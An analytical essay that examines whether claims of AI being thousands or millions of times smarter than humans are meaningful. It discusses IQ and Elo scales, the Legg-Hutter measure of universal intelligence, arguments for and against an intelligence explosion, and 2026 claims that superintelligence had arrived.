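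Experts disagree about whether IQ points mark equal differences in intelligence. RIOT IQ treats the difference between 80 and 90 as equal to the difference between 110 and 120. Stevens was more cautious, and wrote that intelligence tests produce ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. His 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists standard scores, which include IQ, under interval scales, but with a question mark. On either view, intelligence has no zero, so one person's intelligence can't be expressed as a multiple of another's.

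Gawdat multiplied anyway when he went from Einstein's 160 to an IQ of 1,600, in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed. That score would lie

(1,600 − 100) / 15 = 100

standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about one person in 10^2174 scores that high. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. If we tested all eight billion people alive, the top scorer would have an IQ of about 195, because there would be nobody left to outrank. An IQ of 1,600 is therefore not a very high test result, but a number that no test could produce. Son's IQ of 10,000 is 660 standard deviations above the mean and has the same problem.

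People do cite scores above 195. In the same interview, Gawdat put the smartest living person's IQ at 208 or 210, though on the modern scale only about one person in nine trillion would score 210. Such a score was possible under an older method, in which IQ was a quotient. Psychologists divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twenty-one-year-old scored 210. To score 1,600 by that method, a ten-year-old would have to perform like a typical 160-year-old.

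More recently, the programme notes for The Diary Of A CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026) said Gawdat would explain how AI can give people "a 400-point IQ boost". Adding points to an IQ makes more sense than multiplying it, but this boost would take an average person to 500, about 27 standard deviations above the mean.

A real test also has a highest possible score. In *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered* (Scientific American, 2023), the psychologist Eka Roivainen describes giving ChatGPT the parts of the Wechsler test that he could present in writing. He estimated its verbal IQ at 155 from five subtests. It got the maximum score on at least two of them, general knowledge and finding similarities. A machine that was far better at finding similarities would have got the same score on that subtest.

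Even 155 is close to the limit of what the test can measure. On the bell curve, about one person in 8,000 scores that high, but the standardization sample had fewer than 2,500 people. The score also didn't predict much else about the machine, since the same ChatGPT could not answer the question "What is the first name of the father of Sebastian's children?"

### Speed, copies and odds

Some quantities related to intelligence can easily be multiplied. Speed is the most obvious, because durations form a ratio scale. A speed superintelligence that worked a million times faster than a person would get through a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds.

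Speed doesn't measure the quality of thought. If a person would solve a problem in twenty years, a mind that works the same way but a million times faster would solve it in under eleven minutes. But the extra speed wouldn't help with a problem the person could never solve because minds of that kind lack the necessary idea.

The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. That length rose 91-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it is also a duration, and nobody takes the increase to mean that the newer model is 91 times smarter.

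Computing power is a ratio quantity too, and Kurzweil's billion is a ratio of computing power. But Kurzweil has denied that intelligence grows in proportion to it. When the writer Kevin Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, each of which takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms than the last. Kelly printed the reply in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium. If each level takes ten times as much computation as the one before, a billion-fold increase adds nine levels. It's unclear how much more intelligence nine levels would be, but Kurzweil's account gives no reason to call it a billion times as much.

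The number of copies is a count, which Stevens considered the most basic ratio scale of all. A million copies of a program can do a million separate jobs, and for work that divides neatly this is as good as being a million times faster. It helps much less with a single hard problem. Suppose that one copy has a one in a thousand chance of solving the problem, and that the copies' attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of N copies solves it is

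1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^N,

which is 63% for a thousand copies and over 99.99% for ten thousand. A million copies can therefore raise the chance of success by a factor of a thousand at most, because it can't go above 100%. If one copy has no chance at all, neither do a million. In practice, identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and somebody has to recognise the correct answer among all the wrong ones. A million copies of the ChatGPT that Roivainen tested would probably have been a million systems that didn't know the first name of Sebastian's children's father.

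Odds of winning come closer to what people usually mean by being smarter, because they compare two minds directly. Chess players use the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the expected odds in that player's favour are

10^(D/400) to 1,

where a draw counts as half a win for each side. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a gap of 800 points means a hundred to one. Odds of a million to one need a gap of 6 × 400 = 2,400 points.

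The best human chess players have ratings a little above 2,800, and the strongest engines are rated around 3,600. The two sets of ratings come from separate games, so the 800-point gap is only approximate, but it suggests odds of about a hundred to one in favour of a top engine over the best human. An engine would need a rating of about 5,200 for odds of a million to one. Such a rating may be impossible even in principle. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a strong human who manages an occasional draw will keep the odds well below a million to one against any opponent.

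Gaps of 2,400 points do exist further down the scale. Someone that far below the best players would be rated about 400, which is typical of a beginner. In this sense the world's best player is a million times better at chess than a beginner, but it would be strange to conclude that he is a million times smarter.

The figure also depends on the contest. If we ignore draws, a player who is a hundred-to-one favourite in a single game is about a three-million-to-one favourite in a best-of-seven match. A longer match could therefore turn "a hundred times" into "three million times" without any change in either player's skill.

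Other games leave very little room for a smarter player to do better. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing one is right half the time, and guessing at random is right a third of the time. A superintelligence could do no better than half, so it would be right only one and a half times as often as the random player.

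### A measure for every possible agent

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence in a way that would apply to people, animals and machines. Their informal definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards in return. An environment is whatever determines which observations and rewards the agent gets, such as the coin game or chess.

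Their formal measure adds up an agent's performance over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ.
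- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight of the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

This produces some sensible rankings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can do nothing else. A simple program that keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed would score higher. Speed doesn't affect the score, however, because the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits for the agent to act. The copy of Einstein that runs two hundred times faster would have the same universal intelligence as the original.

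No agent can score more than 1, because the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1 and the reward in each is at most 1. If humans score h, no agent can be more than 1/h times as intelligent as a human. With h = 0.2, for example, the limit is five times. A machine could be a million times as intelligent as a person only if humans scored at most one millionth.

Nobody knows what humans score, because no program can compute K for every environment. But a score of one millionth is hard to believe. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments, and those environments carry most of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises this weighting because almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the rest determines almost the entire score.

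The scale's zero point is another problem. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that a very low score is just as hard to get as a very high one. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. (Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations.) The lowest score belongs to an agent that does the same calculations and then chooses the action with the least expected reward. That agent has to understand its environment as well as AIXI does in order to fail so thoroughly, so its low score doesn't mean it is stupid.

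A more natural zero would be the score of an agent that acts at random, which is 1/2 with a suitable choice of weights. With those weights, even AIXI is less than twice as "intelligent" as the random agent. We could subtract 1/2 from every score to put random behaviour at zero, but this changes the ratios. If humans score 0.75 and a machine scores 0.99, the machine is 1.32 times as intelligent as a human before the subtraction and 1.96 times after it. So although the formula for universal intelligence looks like one for a ratio scale, its ratios depend on where we put zero, as they do for temperature in Celsius.

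The ratio also depends on which programming language, or "reference machine" in Legg and Hutter's terms, we choose before measuring anything. The length of the shortest program for an environment varies with the language. A language with a built-in command for chess would make chess a very simple environment and give it a large weight.

Leike and Hutter show how much difference this can make. One of their constructions gives 99.9% of the total weight to an environment in which taking action A first leads to the maximum reward forever, and taking action B first leads to no reward, ever. Any agent that starts with A then scores more than 0.999, and any agent that starts with B scores less than 0.001. If we raise the weight to 99.9999%, every agent that starts with A is at least 999,999 times as intelligent as every agent that starts with B. The agents might be otherwise identical, and a different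 choice of weights would reverse the result. Leike and Hutter also prove that some choice of reference machine makes an agent that does nothing almost as intelligent as any agent can be.

Legg and Hutter knew about this weakness in 2007, but they expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their own proofs are unnatural. But an attempt to define which machines are natural failed, and Leike and Hutter conclude that without such a definition the measure is "entirely subjective". Hutter co-wrote both papers, so this criticism comes from one of the people who proposed the measure.

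Others object to the weights themselves. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the principle as a basis for defining intelligence. If the critics are right, we may learn little about which of two agents is smarter even from their order on this scale, and we would learn still less from the ratio of their scores.

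### Does intelligence have a single dimension?

Kelly objects to the word "smarter" as well as the number. He argues that intelligence isn't a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If it were, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence, and we can't. Squirrels remember where they have hidden thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but they are much worse than people at most other things. Kelly compares a mind to a symphony of many instruments, because symphonies differ in melody and tempo as well as volume. In his view, a machine that solves problems we can't is different from us rather than superior to us.

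One reply is that human abilities tend to be correlated. As Roivainen explains in Scientific American, people who are good at puzzles also tend to be good at defining words, memorising digits and spotting what is missing from a picture. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman concluded that a general factor, which he called g, contributes to all these skills. This makes it reasonable to call one person smarter than another, even though each has many separate abilities.

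But the evidence for g comes from comparing people with one another, and may not carry over to machines. The ChatGPT that Roivainen tested scored a verbal IQ of 155 but failed to solve a child's riddle, which would be very surprising in a person. Newer models have different weaknesses, but we still can't infer from a machine's excellent result on one test that it will do well on another. The correlation also lets us rank people but not calculate how many times smarter one is than another, because the scale has no zero.

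Another reply is to define intelligence by what it achieves, so that it doesn't matter how strange the mind is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this approach in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have little in common, but both turn another form of energy into motion, so both are engines. In the same way, they count anything as intelligent if it predicts what will happen and steers events towards a goal.

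Prediction can be scored objectively by the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Researchers can use this score to measure how many bits of information a reader lacks about the next character of a text. Fewer bits mean a better prediction, and zero is perfect. In 2007, *Universal Intelligence* gave figures of about 1 bit per character of English for people and 1.5 for the best programs.

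Bits per character is a ratio scale, so "a million times better than a person" has a meaning. It means one millionth of a bit per character. That is one bit over a novel of a million characters, so the machine would have to give the exact text of the novel a probability of one half before reading the first word. Even the novelist couldn't have done that before writing it. Prediction this good is impossible because the world isn't predictable enough.

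Steering has no such score, because different minds have different goals. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled while pursuing opposite results. We can still say who is better within one game with fixed rules. For example, the chess program Stockfish steers a chessboard towards checkmate better than any human.

The most direct answer to Kelly is that a machine can be smarter than people even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. If it is at least as good as every person at every mental task, and better at nearly all of them, then it is smarter no matter how we weigh one task against another, such as memory against arithmetic. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence uses this kind of comparison, across "virtually all cognitive domains".

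Kelly seems to accept that it makes sense to talk about one entity doing everything better than humans, because he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". A prediction can only be wrong if it has a meaning, so this is hard to reconcile with his claim that "smarter than humans" has none. His reason for the prediction is that engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs but none as well as a specialised tool, and two centuries after the industrial revolution, still no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

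The comparison with physical machines is a fair warning, but the argument from trade-offs doesn't rule out a general system that surpasses people. Such a system would have to beat people at each task, but it wouldn't have to beat every specialised machine too. It could be worse at chess than Stockfish and still be better than any person. It could also use specialised machines, as people do.

We can take "every task" only so far. Leike and Hutter prove that if we count all the environments a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards what it would do and punishes a rival that acts differently. In an example from Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper, a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Players who answer yes get the money, so an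 intelligent player learns to keep saying yes, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive.

Nobody would call the survivor smarter, but the theorem does mean that "better at everything" has to refer to a list of tasks that excludes contrived traps. A list of the mental work people actually do, such as proving theorems, diagnosing patients, writing novels and running companies, would be enough. People may disagree about what belongs on the list, but they can check each item separately.

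### Comparing gaps instead of multiplying

On an interval scale, we can't say that one value is a multiple of another, but we can compare the sizes of two gaps. Even in Celsius, we can say that the temperature rose twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday. Yudkowsky makes this kind of comparison when he says that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Son's goldfish comparison is also of this kind if we leave out his figure of 10,000 and take him to mean that ASI will be as far above people as people are above goldfish.

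These comparisons still need a scale with equal steps that includes goldfish, people and machines, and nobody has one. IQ doesn't work because its steps come from ranking humans. But the goldfish comparison also has a looser meaning that doesn't depend on equal steps. People can do an enormous range of mental tasks that a goldfish can't, and Son may be making the literal and very bold prediction that ASI will likewise do many things that people can't do at all.

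Part of Wang's phrase "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" can be literally true or false. Mathematicians, doctors and engineers could each check whether a machine had become better than the best people in their own field. But the "1000x" can't be checked unless Wang says what quantity it multiplies. If he chose speed, the number of copies or the odds of winning a particular contest, his claim would be testable, but it would be about only that quantity.

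## How far could machine intelligence grow, and what would more of it achieve?

Machines might far surpass people in intelligence, even if nobody can say by what factor. The main reason to expect this is Good's idea that machines will design better machines. Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, six years before his best-known paper on the idea. He thought the explosion could end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

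### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea into an argument whose premises one can accept or reject separately. He uses three terms:

- "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as the average person.
- "AI+" is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

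The argument then goes as follows:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for AI and decades for each step after it, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years. He also assumes in each premise that nothing stops machines or people from using their abilities. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could stop them.

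Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to imitate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The extension premise depends on how people create AI. If they use a method they can improve, such as a learning algorithm, a better version should give them AI+. Not every method can be extended this way. Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at it doesn't make our babies geniuses. Copying a brain more accurately also stops helping once the copy is as good as the original.

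The amplification premise is Good's argument. Chalmers points out that it holds only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption he calls the "proportionality thesis".

How far intelligence grows depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 97th is ten thousand times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, even an infinite number of generations ends up only 21% above the starting point. Chalmers mentions that his argument could fail this way. He also notes that the thesis doesn't have to hold forever, and that a hundred or so generations might be enough.

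These percentages assume that intelligence has a ratio scale, which it doesn't. Chalmers knows that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. This version requires an ability that helps to create more of itself. Programming might be one, since a good enough programmer can write a program that programs better than its author. Other abilities will grow too if they are correlated with programming. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy.

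### Would the growth last?

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then grow by several orders of magnitude, because growth would have to be both very fast and sustained. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. In one of Bostrom's models, the same increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months.

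Fast growth often slows down. The world's population rose so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known model published in 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population in 2026 is about eight billion.

Bostrom's model produces such fast growth because it assumes that a system becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. In his formula, the difficulty R falls as 1/I. He defended this with Moore's law, reasoning that if roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, improvement must be getting easier. But chips kept improving on schedule because companies put vastly more labour and money into them. Thorstad cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

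Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that machines would face the same problem, since greater intelligence doesn't replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

However, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes the work that each improvement takes from the pace of improvement over time. Progress can accelerate while every step gets harder, provided that the amount of work grows faster than the difficulty. In an intelligence explosion, the machines would supply the extra work. The history of Moore's law therefore removes Bostrom's evidence for an explosion, but it doesn't show that one can't happen, and Thorstad doesn't claim that it does. He argues that such an extraordinary prediction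 needs very good evidence and doesn't have it.

Thorstad is most convincing on Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers says that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that it enabled Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also concerns Turing's design ability rather than his intelligence, and Thorstad thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing such machines.

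Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

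This is a weak reason to expect slow progress, though, because whether progress is linear depends on the unit. A chess program that gains 400 rating points every decade improves linearly in rating, but because ratings are logarithmic, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade.

Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure on which performance grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a candidate. But on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, models gain only about 15 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Both measures describe the same models, and there is no special reason to treat either as the true scale of intelligence.

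### Can a single mind improve itself?

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the idea of a lone machine that makes itself smarter. He argued that intelligence can't be separated from a body, an environment and a culture. Most people with very high IQs don't achieve anything extraordinary, and most of what humans can do depends on things outside their heads, such as books, tools and institutions. No individual has ever designed a mind smarter than their own. Chollet wrote that if this happens, it will take a civilisation many decades, and that a somewhat smarter machine won't be able to do it alone either.

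*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), however, describes recursive self-improvement as something that many AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres might do together, rather than one program rewriting itself. Present models also start out with a good part of human culture, because companies train them on an enormous amount of writing. Chollet's argument works well against a single isolated intelligence, but less well against a million copies that can draw on human knowledge and run experiments.

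Chollet also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist. Science produces instruments, computers and theories that make further science easier, but its progress hasn't exploded. In his view, science has advanced at a roughly constant pace, even though the number of scientists and their budgets have grown exponentially, because each improvement runs into diminishing returns or a new bottleneck.

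People who expect an intelligence explosion can answer that a scientific discovery doesn't create new scientists, who take about 25 years to raise and educate, whereas a better AI model adds research labour as soon as its owners can run copies of it. This difference is real, but the extra labour still might not outpace the diminishing returns.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out how strong the loop would have to be. They ask when progress in AI would keep speeding up by itself, with no increase in the number of human researchers or the amount of computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but in their model self-sustaining acceleration depends on the product of three quantities:

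1. The return to research. This is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. An algorithm has improved if a model needs less computing power to reach the same ability.
2. How much more research gets done when AI models become more capable.
3. How much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one proportionally faster. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, growth from the loop alone gradually dies out, although companies can still make rapid progress by adding people and chips.

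The return to research comes out at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. To measure capability, Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's index, and they estimate the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5. The condition is then

1 × (gain in research per index point) × 6.5 > 1,

so a model that scores one point higher has to make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would meet the condition.

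Nobody has measured this gain directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

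The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from a survey in which people judged their own productivity. If so, the loop is weaker than 9% suggests. But an average over 16 points could hide a much larger effect from the latest few, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. The threshold is also uncertain. If the return to research were 0.5 instead of 1, a point would have to add about 31%. The estimate is therefore a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun, but it is little help in predicting whether one will begin in the next few years.

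An acceleration might also be short. AI models are likely to help more with some parts of AI research than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI cuts the first to almost nothing but can't improve the second. Training then needs about half as much computing power as before, and AI can't reduce it further. The acceleration could also be limited to work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, while abilities that are harder to check improve more slowly.

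Some of the obstacles are political. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least twenty American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median forecaster with an excellent record gave an 8% chance.

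### What a million-fold advantage would buy

Suppose machines become a million times better than people in some quantity that we can multiply, such as speed. How much this achieves depends on the problem, and for some problems it is surprisingly little.

| Advantage | Extra choices in a brute-force search | Extra error-doubling times in a forecast, at most | Speed-up of a project if a tenth of it is waiting |
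|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 | 9.91 times |
| 10,000 times | 13 | 13 | 9.99 times |
| 1 million times | 20 | 20 | Just under 10 times |
| 1 billion times | 30 | 30 | Just under 10 times |

The advantage is speed in the search and the project, and precise measurement in the forecast. In these cases, the difference between Son's ten thousand and a billion hardly matters, even though it looks enormous.

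#### Brute-force search

If a problem with n yes-or-no choices can be solved only by trying every combination, each additional choice doubles the work, because there are 2^n combinations. Since 2^20 is about a million, a machine a million times faster than people can handle about 20 more choices in the same time. If people could manage 60 choices, the machine could manage about 80. To manage 120, it would have to be about 10^18 times faster than people.

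Encryption relies on this. If the only way to break a code is to try every possible key, a defender can cancel an attacker's million-fold advantage in speed by adding 20 bits to the key.

But most useful problems have some structure that a clever solver can exploit. One example is finding the shortest route through a set of points. With 85,900 points, the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, so no computer could ever try them all. Yet in 2006 the mathematician William Cook and his colleagues found the shortest route for a problem of that size from chip manufacturing, and proved that no other route was shorter. They used mathematics that rules out vast numbers of routes at once. For a delivery company, a route 1% longer than the shortest is usually good enough, and it is far easier to find.

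Protein folding is another example. A typical protein could in principle take an astronomical number of shapes, but AlphaFold often predicts the right one without trying them all.

A machine that was better at finding such shortcuts could therefore do much more than the table suggests. Quality matters more than speed here, because a good idea can make an impossible search easy. Such an idea may not always exist, however. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest versions of many search problems have no fast general solution, although nobody has proved it.

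#### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until a forecast is useless. If the error doubles every day, measurements a million times more precise extend the forecast by about 20 days, because 20 doublings multiply the error by about a million. Thinking faster about the same measurements doesn't improve the forecast beyond a certain point.

Weather forecasting shows why 20 doublings is a maximum. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that day-to-day weather can be usefully forecast about ten days ahead, and that reducing the errors in the starting measurements tenfold would extend this by as much as five days. A tenfold reduction is 3.3 doublings, so each doubling adds about a day and a half at most. At that rate, making the measurements a million times better, which is about 20 doublings,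 would add at most 30 days.

In reality they would add far less. The smallest errors are in small features of the atmosphere, such as individual clouds, and errors there grow much faster than in large storms. Zhang and colleagues therefore think there is a limit to how far ahead we can forecast, even with nearly perfect measurements and models. Meteorologists usually put that limit at about two weeks. Someone who measured the weather a million times more precisely than we do might forecast it four or five days further ahead.

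Intelligence is still useful in a chaotic world. Averages can be predictable even when details aren't. For example, we know that London will be warmer next July than next January. Acting well also doesn't always require a long forecast. A sailor who doesn't know next month's weather can still cross an ocean by adjusting course as the weather changes, and someone who adjusts faster and more skilfully will do better.

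People may also be far from the limits of prediction. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) approached this question through studies of human experts. Experts recognise which features of a situation matter and can imagine how it will develop. They learn this through practice with quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters get such feedback every day and become good at their job. Intelligence analysts often never find out whether they were right, and long experience improves their predictions much less.

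The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years studying experts' long-term political forecasts and found that the experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, concluded that such forecasting is impossible. Hitler, Stalin and Mao could each have been conceived female, and nobody could have worked out how the twentieth century would then have gone.

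Some people can forecast more accurately over shorter periods. Tetlock later helped run a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The best participants, whom he called superforecasters, were more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information. They also predicted events 300 days away better than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects. Much of their advantage came from thinking more carefully about what would have to happen for the answer to be yes or no.

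If some people can predict events three times as far ahead as others using the same public information, machines can probably improve on people too. Sotala also concludes that an AI might plausibly become a major or even dominant actor within days or weeks. His evidence for this is weaker, because it shows only that we know of no limit that rules it out. His own account of expertise gives a reason for doubt, since a machine learning politics has to wait for elections and wars, while a chess program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result.

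#### Waiting for experiments

Suppose that a research project takes ten years, and that people spend nine of those years thinking and one waiting for experiments. If a machine thinks k times faster and the waiting takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/k).

The factor stays below ten however large k becomes, because the year of waiting remains. Thorstad makes the same point about computer programs. If nine tenths of a program's running time can be shortened and one tenth can't, the program can become at most ten times faster.

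In The Technium, Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no machine could discover how cells age by reading everything biologists have written, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Somebody has to do the experiments, which can't go faster than living cells grow.

But the tenth of the project spent waiting for experiments can shrink, because a better scientist chooses better experiments and needs fewer of them. If a machine could manage with a tenth of the usual waiting time, waiting would take only a hundredth of the original project's time, and the maximum speed-up would rise from ten to a hundred. Laboratories can also run many experiments at once. A machine with enough equipment could test a thousand drugs side by side instead of waiting for each result before choosing the next.

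This works less well when each experiment depends on the result of the last, or when the process itself is slow. Finding out whether a drug helps people twenty years later takes twenty years, no matter how many patients are in the trial. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell for Epoch AI. According to the report's title, "parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity" even after machines have taken over research. AI research also has slow experiments, because testing an idea for a better model often means training a model.

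In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much an extra unit of intelligence achieves when other factors limit progress. The factors he lists include the speed of the physical world, missing data, chaos, human institutions and the laws of physics.

He imagined machines smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with millions of copies each working perhaps ten to a hundred times faster than a person. Even so, he expected them to speed up biology only about tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten years. He thought a hundredfold speed-up was unlikely because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time.

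A million copies at ten times human speed do as much thinking as ten million people, and Amodei estimates that this would speed up progress tenfold. His figure is far below the multipliers in the speeches, even though he has every reason to think highly of AI. It is still only an informed guess, and he expected it to rise as machines find ways around some of the obstacles, for example by inventing faster experimental methods. Even a tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary. If it had begun in 1900, medicine would have reached the level of the year 2000 by 1910.

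### The example of the chimpanzee

A small difference between minds can also matter far more than these calculations suggest. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and consists of much the same kinds of cells, yet only people have writing, vaccines and spacecraft. Making a chimpanzee think a million times faster would not give it any of these things. If a machine differed from people as people differ from chimpanzees, that difference might matter far more than its speed.

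There may not be room for another difference of this kind. Kelly asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum, or close to it, since every other physical quantity we know of has a limit. Chalmers agrees that physics imposes limits but doubts that the human brain is anywhere near them. His view is easier to defend, because our brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those restrictions had produced the best mind that physics allows.

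Chollet's essay suggests that most of the distance between a chimpanzee and an astronaut comes from accumulated culture rather than from the brain. People had brains like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone did science. But the brain still matters, because chimpanzees raised in human homes never picked up that culture as children do. Perhaps a modest change in the brain let people build on each other's discoveries, and culture then took a very long time to accumulate. Machines could accumulate it much faster than our ancestors did, since they would start with our culture and could share a new skill by copying it.

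## How close had AI systems come by late 2026?

On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk announced on X that superintelligence had arrived, and on the same day Alexandr Wang wrote that it was close. The economics blogger Noah Smith had argued earlier that it was already here. Musk's and Smith's claims are literal and concern the present, so we can test them now by checking whether any AI system greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains.

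Musk gave no argument in the post that Mint quotes, but Smith gives one in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He writes that computers had superhuman memory and speed long before 2022 but couldn't handle language or concepts, and that language models raised those abilities to roughly the human level. A system that combines all of these, he argues, can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once, which no person can do.

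Smith concedes that AI is "jagged", meaning people are still better at some things. He doesn't think this matters, because chimpanzees have better working memory than people and nobody concludes from this that people aren't intelligent. That would be a good reply if the exceptions were small, but the ones he allows are large. He suspects that AI may never get much better than thoughtful people at judgement, intuition or seeing patterns in sparse data. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who sounds superhuman when he talks about mathematics but like "a fairly smart normal dude" when he talks about where to get lunch.

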